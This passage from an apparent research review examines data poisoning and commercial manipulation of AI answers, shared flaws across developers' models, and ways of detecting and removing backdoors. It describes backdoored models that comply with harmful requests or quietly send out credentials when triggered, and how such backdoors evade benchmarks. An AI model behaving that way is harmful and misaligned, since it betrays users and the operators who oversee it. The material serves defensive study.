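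Established publishers have also entered the market. Purcell (2026), in *Marketing to the machines*, relays a report in the trade publication Press Gazette that Time and Axios now sell their own prominence in AI answers to advertisers. Time's chief operating officer described one product, which the company does not publish on the web, as "just marketing to the bots". Ordinary readers could not notice a false or one-sided claim in it.

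### Thousands of sellers without a campaign

Visibility in an answer is limited, so when one seller gains it, another usually loses it. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five source pages at once, the page that Google ranked fifth increased its share of the answer by 115.1%, while the top page's share fell by 30.3%. They saw this as an opportunity for small businesses. But it also gives the leading company a reason to optimize its pages just to keep its place, so promotion can keep growing even if nobody gains from it in the long run.

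Publishing more articles about a subject is cheap and seems to increase its citations. Liu and colleagues posted between one and 20 articles about each of six invented subjects on a single Chinese site. The subject with one article received 24 citations, and the one with 20 received 128. The subjects differed, so the number of articles may not explain the whole difference, but a vendor who charges about a dollar a post has little reason to publish only one.

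This already happens without coordination, as in the self-promotional lists that Germain described. PPC Land reports that search specialists noticed them in Google's AI answers as early as May 2025. Each company ranks itself first, so the lists partly cancel one another out. Different chatbots may therefore name different winners, which would not be a common-mode flaw in the strict sense.

The greater risk probably comes from claims that benefit a whole industry. Makers of slug poison disagree about whose is best, but they all gain if people believe it is safe around pets. If each maker publishes pages saying so and few vets write about the subject, every chatbot that searches for it will find much the same one-sided material. The makers would not need to coordinate, and each page might look like ordinary marketing.

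### From search results to trained models

The experiments and cases above concern live search, and the evidence that promotion has entered trained models is less direct. DFRLab got a Llama model to recite a press release, which shows that at least one promotional text reached a large model's training data. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between companies in small models, but these mostly faded in post-training. Neither result shows that commercial GEO has changed a chatbot's preferences.

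Training data may well include GEO pages because they are ordinary text on ordinary pages, unlike the automated advertisements that Common Crawl misses. They may also pass quality filters. Liu and colleagues made their test articles easy for chatbots to use by including short paragraphs, subheadings, statistics, and questions with answers. DCLM's quality classifier favors clear answers and explanations, so it might give such pages high scores. Researchers could test this by running known GEO pages through the open filters and searching FineWeb for companies' rankings of themselves.

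### Responses from search companies

On May 15, 2026, Google changed its spam policy to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", for which it may lower a site's ranking or remove the site from results. Gizmodo notes that the policy sentence containing this phrase had not previously mentioned AI. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes the change as a clarification of existing rules, which already prohibited hidden text, mass-producing low-value pages and buying expired domains to manipulate rankings.

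The policy does much less about undisclosed promotion. Google allows paid links if the page's code marks them as sponsored. A program that extracts only the text would discard that mark, so the praise could reach a model without any sign that somebody had paid for it. The rules on paid links also don't cover an article that recommends a product without linking to it, though other parts of the policy might.

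Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that regulators and experts in China issued warnings after the broadcast. Five months later, Caixin Global still described the risk from abusive GEO as growing sharply.

Wen and colleagues propose that chatbots disclose commercial influence within the answer and that outside auditors test for it. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how much of an answer can come from one site and giving less weight to new posts on sites that are open to anyone. They have not tested either idea, and the limit could hurt answers to narrow questions that only one specialist site covers well.

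These measures all concern live search. A promotional page that Google removes from its results is still on the web, where Common Crawl and other developers' crawlers can collect it for training.

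## Whether different developers' models would share the flaw

Planted comments, propaganda and promotional pages can all enter several developers' training data, but they may not leave the same flaw in each model. If they do, asking a second chatbot is a less useful way to check the first one's answer.

### A simple model of shared failure

Suppose a dog owner asks five companies' chatbots whether a slug poison is safe for dogs, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly saying yes. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.01<sup>5</sup>, or one in ten billion.

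Engineers usually allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, it divides each component's risk of failure in two. If the total risk is p, a fraction b of it comes from causes that make every component fail together, and the rest comes from causes that affect one component alone. The chance that all n components fail is then about:

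bp + ((1 − b)p)<sup>n</sup>

If a tenth of each chatbot's risk is shared, b is 0.1. The first term is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The second is 0.009<sup>5</sup>, which is less than one in ten billion. All five chatbots are therefore wrong about once in a thousand times, ten million times as often as when b is zero. The table gives the chance that every chatbot is wrong:

| Shared fraction (b) | Two chatbots | Five chatbots |
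|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.001 | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |

When b is 0.1, asking five chatbots instead of two barely lowers the risk that they all fail together, because the shared part of the risk stays the same however many are asked. Even a b of 0.001 makes a joint failure of all five 100,000 times as likely as it would be if b were 0.

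Nobody has measured b for poisoning. For safety equipment, a checklist in the international standard IEC 61508 gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the type of equipment and the precautions taken. These figures are a poor guide to poisoning, because a poisoner can look for whatever the models have in common.

The formula also assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail, but a planted page may affect some models and miss others. Suppose a campaign gives each of five models an independent 50% chance of picking up the flaw. All five would have it about 3% of the time, but at least three would have it half the time. So a campaign that is unlikely to affect every developer could still affect most of them.

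Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, the common feature that exposes several components to that cause. For the hospital's generators, the root cause is water and the coupling factor is the shared tank. For poisoning, the root cause is the planted text, and the coupling factors include shared crawls, shared filters and similar training methods.

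### Similar poison in different model families

Backdoors work in several separately trained families of models. Souly and colleagues planted them in their own models, in Pythia, and, through fine-tuning, in two finished models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trigger made Llama comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. The team repeated some of the Llama experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

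Susceptibility to backdoors is therefore unlikely to be specific to one company's design. But the study planted different behaviors in different settings, so it did not test the same set of documents on several models. In the fine-tuning tests, the researchers also chose the training data, which bypassed the crawls and filters that might have kept the poison out of one company's model.

Hu and colleagues found that poison worked best when written as ordinary prose. This should help a poisoner reach several companies' models, because ordinary prose does not have to match any company's conversation format. However, all of the team's models used the same basic design, web collection and post-training, so the study did not test how well the poison works across different developers' models.

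### Correlated errors across developers

Models from different developers often make the same mistakes on ordinary tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

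Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar.

Models can agree more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored each pair's agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The average was about 0.14 overall, 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns, and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar, so even quite different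 models shared some errors.

The correlation is stronger among some of the best recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time. But the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. When the team added three Gemini models, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies (0.42) as between Gemini models (0.40).

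In the beta-factor model, the correlation between two components' failures is roughly equal to b when failures are rare, so a correlation of 0.56 would mean that more than half of each judge's errors came from shared causes. That figure is unreliable because the comparison used only 400 questions and each judge got only about 30 of them wrong. If the answer key was wrong on ten questions, good judges would all appear to get those ten wrong, which would account for a third of their errors. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong answer keys for weaker models, but wrong answer keys matter more for accurate ones.

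### Whether hard questions explain the correlation

Two models can both fail a question because it is hard, without sharing a flaw. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated how difficult each question was and measured only the agreement between models that difficulty could not explain. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative.

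But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model learned the same falsehood, the question would look hard, and the method would hide the shared flaw. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models. Analyzed alone, these models seemed almost independent of one another, but the correlation emerged as the researchers added other companies' models. They conclude that the data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

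Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for question difficulty, measured with weaker models, and the correlation between the leading models hardly changed. This is some evidence against the exam explanation, although the same questions may not be hard for both weak and strong models.

Two models that fail on the same hard questions are poor checks on each other for someone comparing chatbots, whatever the cause of the shared errors. The cause matters a great deal to a poisoner, though, because only errors that come from shared text suggest that planting text would work.

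Shared text has several rivals as an explanation:

- **Common human error.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT had a similar pattern across subjects to those of the models (a correlation of 0.87). The models may have learned mistakes that people were already making. The comparison covers only five subjects, so it is weak evidence.
- **Post-training.** *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) attributes shared errors to training on preferences, as its title states. But when Hossain and colleagues gave three small models a kind of reinforcement learning, their errors became slightly less correlated.
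- **Other models' outputs.** Developers train on text from one another's models, which could pass on mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. The study does not establish why.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports the largest correlation in this research, an average of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but this correlation is also the least informative. The paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every model's error includes the same outcome, so even forecasters who guessed at random around 50% would have highly correlated errors.

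None of these correlations is an estimate of b for poisoning, because the errors came from everything the models had learned or failed to learn, while a poisoner adds a few pages on one subject.

### A phrase from a bad scan

The closest accidental parallel to poisoning is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two articles from the 1950s. The software that digitized them joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase then appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

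Snoswell and colleagues gave models passages from the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, and it persisted in the later GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it. The researchers compared what was known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

If they are right, a handful of documents put the same error into two companies' models. Like a backdoor trigger, the phrase appeared on almost no other pages. But completing a passage from the original paper is much easier than repeating a false claim in answer to a question, so the result is closer to DFRLab's recitation of an RT article than to a planted belief.

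The evidence for Common Crawl is also indirect. GPT-2 and BERT are far smaller than GPT-3, so they might not have memorized the phrase even if they had trained on it. Claude could have learned it from later papers or from text that another model wrote. In Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, the software engineer Alexander Magazinov similarly wondered whether an AI model had picked up the phrase and other authors had then plagiarized the model's text.

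### The seahorse emoji

Several chatbots have repeatedly said that there is a seahorse emoji, although none has ever existed. duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes the researcher Theia Vogel, who found this error in GPT-5, Claude and other models. Vogel suggests that the models may have learned it from text written by the many people who misremember such an emoji. Vogel also suggests that people and models may both have inferred that the emoji exists because so many other sea animals have one. In that case, the models could share the error even if no page in their training data stated it.

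The models' design may add to the confusion. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) reports that a model has no token for a seahorse emoji, so it outputs the nearest emoji it has instead. This explains why a chatbot prints the wrong emoji, but not why it responds as if a seahorse emoji exists.

Futurism reports that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4 got the question wrong, while Google's AI Mode answered correctly and called the emoji a collective false memory. However, AI Mode searches the web and may have found an article about the mistake, so its answer does not show what the underlying model had learned.

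The seahorse example is therefore weaker evidence that shared pages spread flaws than the microscopy phrase is, but it better shows that several companies' models can agree on something false that nobody planted. A tester who finds the same false claim in five models still has to rule out that they arrived at it independently before attributing it to a shared page.

### What could keep the models different

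Developers crawl the web at different times, filter pages differently, give different weight to the pages they keep, and use different post-training. Each difference could protect some models, but a larger poisoning campaign can overcome some of these differences.

Suppose someone posts poisoned comments on suitable pages, and three developers crawl all of those pages. The first developer's pipeline lets 4% of the comments through, roughly the rate Graf and colleagues measured for Dolma 3's pipeline. The rates for the other two developers are invented, but on other poisoned text, published filters have differed by more than these three rates do.

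| Comments that pass | Poisoned documents from 10,000 comments | From 100,000 comments |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 400 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100 |

If 250 documents are enough and 100 are not, as with Souly and colleagues' gibberish trigger, the smaller campaign would affect only the first developer's model before post-training. The larger one would affect the first two developers' models but not the third's. These results could change if developers weight pages differently, since one might use a highly rated page several times.

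Adding more poison may not easily overcome post-training, since it made little difference in Graf and colleagues' largest model. But if developers use similar post-training, it could also miss the same flaw in every model, because ordinary training examples rarely contain a poisoner's trigger.

These differences protect better against a small or short campaign than against publishing on the scale of state media, which seems to have biased several companies' models.

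### The same claim, trigger or strength

Models can share a false claim but use it differently. Five chatbots might all say that a slug poison is harmless to dogs, but one might say so only when asked directly, while another might recommend the poison to dog owners. Someone who compares their answers could be misled either way, although the second chatbot is more dangerous.

The poisoner writes the trigger into the documents, so different developers' models that learn a backdoor from the same documents should respond to the same string. An attacker could then put that string on one web page and wait for any affected company's agent to read it.

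Even if different developers' models shared a trigger, the backdoor would probably not be equally strong in all of them. When Hu and colleagues trained the same model three times, changing only the random seed, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 24% to 84%. Different companies' models would also differ in how they were trained.

If a trigger works better in some models than in others, that helps people who compare models more than it helps the users of any one model. Suppose a trigger works 90% of the time in one model and 10% of the time in each of four others. If the models respond independently, all five will fail together in less than one in 10,000 attempts. But the first model's users are still in serious danger, and an attacker who needs only one agent to run a harmful program may not care about the other four.

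### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test that passes one fixed set of poisoned pages through several developers' full pipelines. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers write pages containing a harmless trigger, a false claim about an invented subject, and a false claim that many real pages contradict.
2. They add these pages to a stored copy of a web crawl, without publishing them, and give every developer the same copy.
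3. Each developer extracts, filters and weights the text in its usual way, and counts the planted pages that remain.
4. Each developer trains models with and without the planted pages, then applies its normal post-training.
5. An independent group asks all the models the same questions with web search switched off.

The counts in the third step would show whether different filters keep the same pages. Testing before and after post-training would show whether later training removes the flaw from every model or only from some. The models without planted pages are essential for identifying false answers that a model might have guessed anyway. Each developer would also need several runs, because Hu and colleagues' results varied so much. A second round could use crawls from different dates, since giving every developer the same copy removes one of the differences that might protect their models.

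The results would also give a first estimate of b for these pages. That estimate might not apply to another campaign, because a trigger that no other page mentions could spread very differently from a claim that thousands of pages contradict.

Training even small models this way is expensive, and companies would have to reveal something about how their private filters perform. Souly and colleagues' study is a partial precedent, since its team included researchers from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies plant harmless backdoors in their own training runs, and companies could build on this by all agreeing to use the same documents.

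Academic researchers could start by running the public DCLM, FineWeb and Dolma 3 pipelines with and without poison, three times each. This would take 18 models, compared with the 72 that Souly and colleagues trained for their main experiment. The researchers could also compare post-training by putting each model through two or three published methods. This would not reproduce any company's private filters, but it would be the first direct measurement of how often the same planted pages cause the same flaw in models built in different ways.

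## Finding and removing a shared flaw

If several developers' models shared a planted flaw, the developers would be in the best position to find it, because they have the training data and the models' weights. Outside researchers can examine the weights of open models, but people who use a closed chatbot can only ask it questions.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A benchmark's fixed questions are very unlikely to contain a poisoner's trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into roughly 800 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models' average scores on four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of those of matching unpoisoned models.

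Scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, shifted by up to 10%. They fell when the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests and rose when it made the model's answers negative. Hughes and colleagues suggest that developers watch for such changes. But the researchers saw them by comparing each model with an otherwise identical clean model, which a developer with poisoned pretraining data would not have.

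### What comparing models can reveal

Comparing several chatbots' answers can expose a false claim that only one of them makes, but not one that they all repeat. It is even less likely to expose a shared backdoor, because the models behave normally unless the tester happens to include the trigger.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a detector that compares two models' internal activity. They train a reference model, which they assume is clean, to imitate a suspect model's activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference learns the suspect's normal behavior but not its backdoor, because those prompts do not trigger it. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

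One backdoored model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of test prompts, the Harry Potter group produced the largest difference, even though its prompts did not express the obsession that triggered the backdoor. The method ranked relevant prompts well above chance for all eight backdoored models. However, all the tested models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the method is much less useful if the trigger is an arbitrary string unlike any ordinary prompt.

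A clean reference model is especially hard to find when the flaw is shared. If both models learned the same backdoor from the same crawl, they might react to the trigger in much the same way, and the difference between them could disappear. A model trained before the planted pages went online would be a better reference than another company's current model, but the tester would need to know roughly when the pages appeared.

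### Defenses before training

Hashes and delayed snapshots can protect particular datasets, but a general web crawl needs other defenses. Graf and colleagues propose three changes to curation pipelines but did not test them.

A pipeline could remove comments, or filter them separately from the rest of the page. This would block the route the team measured, but it would also remove some useful discussion, and it would not stop a poisoner who owns the whole page.

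Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, but a poisoner willing to open accounts could still post on many other pages.

Finally, developers could compare captures of a page from successive crawls and flag new comments. Most new comments are harmless, so flagged pages would still need closer checking. This method also can't be used on a page with no earlier capture, and about 38% of the addresses in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl were new.

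Hu and colleagues point out that a filter would have to catch nearly all of the poison, because a small amount is enough. If an attacker gets 25,000 poisoned pages into a crawl and needs 250 of them in the training text, a filter that removes 99% of the poisoned pages would still leave enough. Their most effective poison was also ordinary prose, which gives a filter little to recognize.

Material from known operations is easier to find. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for one of the Pravda network's sites, and the archive's maintainers could do the same for every site on a list. But a search by address misses copies on other sites. Searching for matching wording, as Waight and colleagues did, would catch much more propaganda, but it would also flag news reports and fact-checks that quote the propaganda.

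### Scanning a finished model

A Microsoft team developed a scanner that needs to know neither the trigger nor the planted behavior. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the poison. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, using 510 different settings, so that the model recites fragments of its training data.
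2. It picks out strings that recur in those fragments.
3. It puts each string before ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. With a trigger, the model processes the string almost separately from the question, and its output becomes less random and unlike its normal answer.
4. It flags the model if any of the ten best candidates changes the output strongly enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and five of six with a backdoor that inserted security flaws into code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

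These backdoors all came from fine-tuning, in which poison can make up a substantial part of a small dataset. A model may memorize much less from a few hundred poisoned pages among billions. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorization in their own backdoored model, even though they also used fine-tuning. The scanner might also miss Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor because that trigger makes the output more random.

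Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. The scanner also needs the model's files, so only the company that owns a closed model can scan it.

Hughes and colleagues tested an easier task, in which the auditor knows what harmful behavior to look for but not what triggers it. For each model, they tried about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, then ranked them all by how often each produced the behavior. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests. This is close to a best case, because the researchers put the trigger on the list. A list of every pair of those tokens would have 576 million entries, so even a two-token trigger would be much harder to find this way. Three automatic search methods that did not start from such a list never found the trigger.

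They also found many false triggers. In one test, 97% of the random tokens made a model label harmful requests as safe, so the real trigger did not stand out. A further check based on the model's weights removed most of the false triggers.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that auditors must know the attacker's objective to avoid many false alarms, because harmless instructions such as "Respond Spanish:" also change a model's behavior. Microsoft's results are some evidence against this, since its scanner was not given the objective and raised no false alarms, but those results mostly concern simple backdoors.

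### Whether retraining is the only remedy

DFRLab considers a full retrain the only way to fix a model with poisoned training data. According to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), one training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If DFRLab is right, a company might well leave a minor flaw unfixed.

Experiments with known triggers contradict this view. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors came from the original pretraining, and the team planted the rest by continuing pretraining on poisoned text. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on more web text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the samples and following it with the normal continuation. Twenty training steps were enough, or about 84 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with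 pretraining. Training on the same kind of text without the trigger had no effect.

Removing one backdoor sometimes removed others. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore the trigger for German, the model also stopped responding to the trigger for French. A developer could therefore plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a similar method.

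This may not work against a real attack, for two reasons. First, backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the other kinds, and the harmful command in Hu and colleagues' study was also largely fixed text. Second, Bouger and colleagues' triggers all consisted of three unusual words, so an attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the ones a developer plants.

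Developers can also remove a known backdoor without any training. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared a model's internal activity with and without the trigger, then edited the weights to cancel the difference. For backdoors that inserted malicious code, this reduced the success rate to 0%. A simpler version of the edit made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, so the researchers designed the final method to preserve the model's ability to refuse. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that switching off selected internal features also suppressed backdoors that made models change language.

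Removing a backdoor is less certain when its trigger is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialized training method that weakened backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, but notes that this does not guarantee a model is clean.

False beliefs may be even harder to remove. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models gave the right capitals when asked directly but still led to wrong decisions. *Position* (2026) describes tests of unlearning methods, which are meant to remove the influence of particular training data. They often failed to remove the planted behavior, even though the researchers had identified poisoned examples for them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, adds that knowledge a model seems to have lost can return after harmless further training. A correction might therefore stop working when the developer next updates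 the model.

Retraining can also fail to remove the flaw. If a developer has not found the planted pages, a new model trained on the same crawl with the same filters could learn it again.

DFRLab's claim is therefore wrong for simple triggers that the developer knows about, at least in models of the sizes tested. Nobody has shown that a cheaper remedy works reliably for unknown triggers or false beliefs.

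### Limits on what an agent can do

Operators can reduce the harm from a backdoor that nobody has found, because whatever the trigger is, the agent has to issue a harmful command before any damage is done. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, checking commands before they run, isolating the agent from the rest of the computer, giving it few permissions, and requiring a person's approval for risky actions.

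The best evidence for monitoring an agent's tool use comes from the backdoor in *SilentCall*. Once the date reached a chosen year, the agent sent out login credentials while doing its normal work, and its visible answer stayed the same. Defenders could not have filtered the trigger out of the agent's input without knowing which date mattered. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) reports that the backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and that standard alignment tests missed it, but monitoring the agent's tool use could catch it.

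These limits can work even if every developer's model has the same backdoor, because they do not rely on the model behaving well. A monitor that is itself a language model is the exception, because it might have learned the backdoor from the same pages. A fixed rule against running programs from unfamiliar addresses avoids this problem but would also block some legitimate software. None of these measures helps if the harm comes from a false answer about slug poison.

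### Who could act for every developer

Website platforms can stop planted comments before any crawler collects them. Graf and colleagues note that WordPress and similar platforms run a large share of the pages with comments. They could require accounts, limit how fast people post, and flag repetitive comments. These measures would also protect companies that use their own crawlers instead of Common Crawl.

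Common Crawl could label pages that match known influence operations, much as it already labels pages that passed GneissWeb's filter. It could add these labels to both old and new crawls, and developers could decide which pages to drop. The maintainers of collections such as FineWeb could remove planted pages from new versions, though not from copies that developers already have.

Comparing models may not reveal a backdoor they share, but a developer that finds one could help the others. The models would probably have the same trigger, so other companies could test for it immediately and try the removal methods that take fewer resources.

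Companies may have no legal duty to share such a discovery. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators. But it defines these incidents by the harm they cause, so a backdoor that nobody has used would probably not count.

Developers also publish little that outsiders can check. Anthropic researchers took part in the studies by Souly, Hu and their colleagues, but those studies did not test whether Claude models contain planted text. If researchers found poisoned pages in one Common Crawl release, they could not tell from most companies' training summaries which companies had trained on it.
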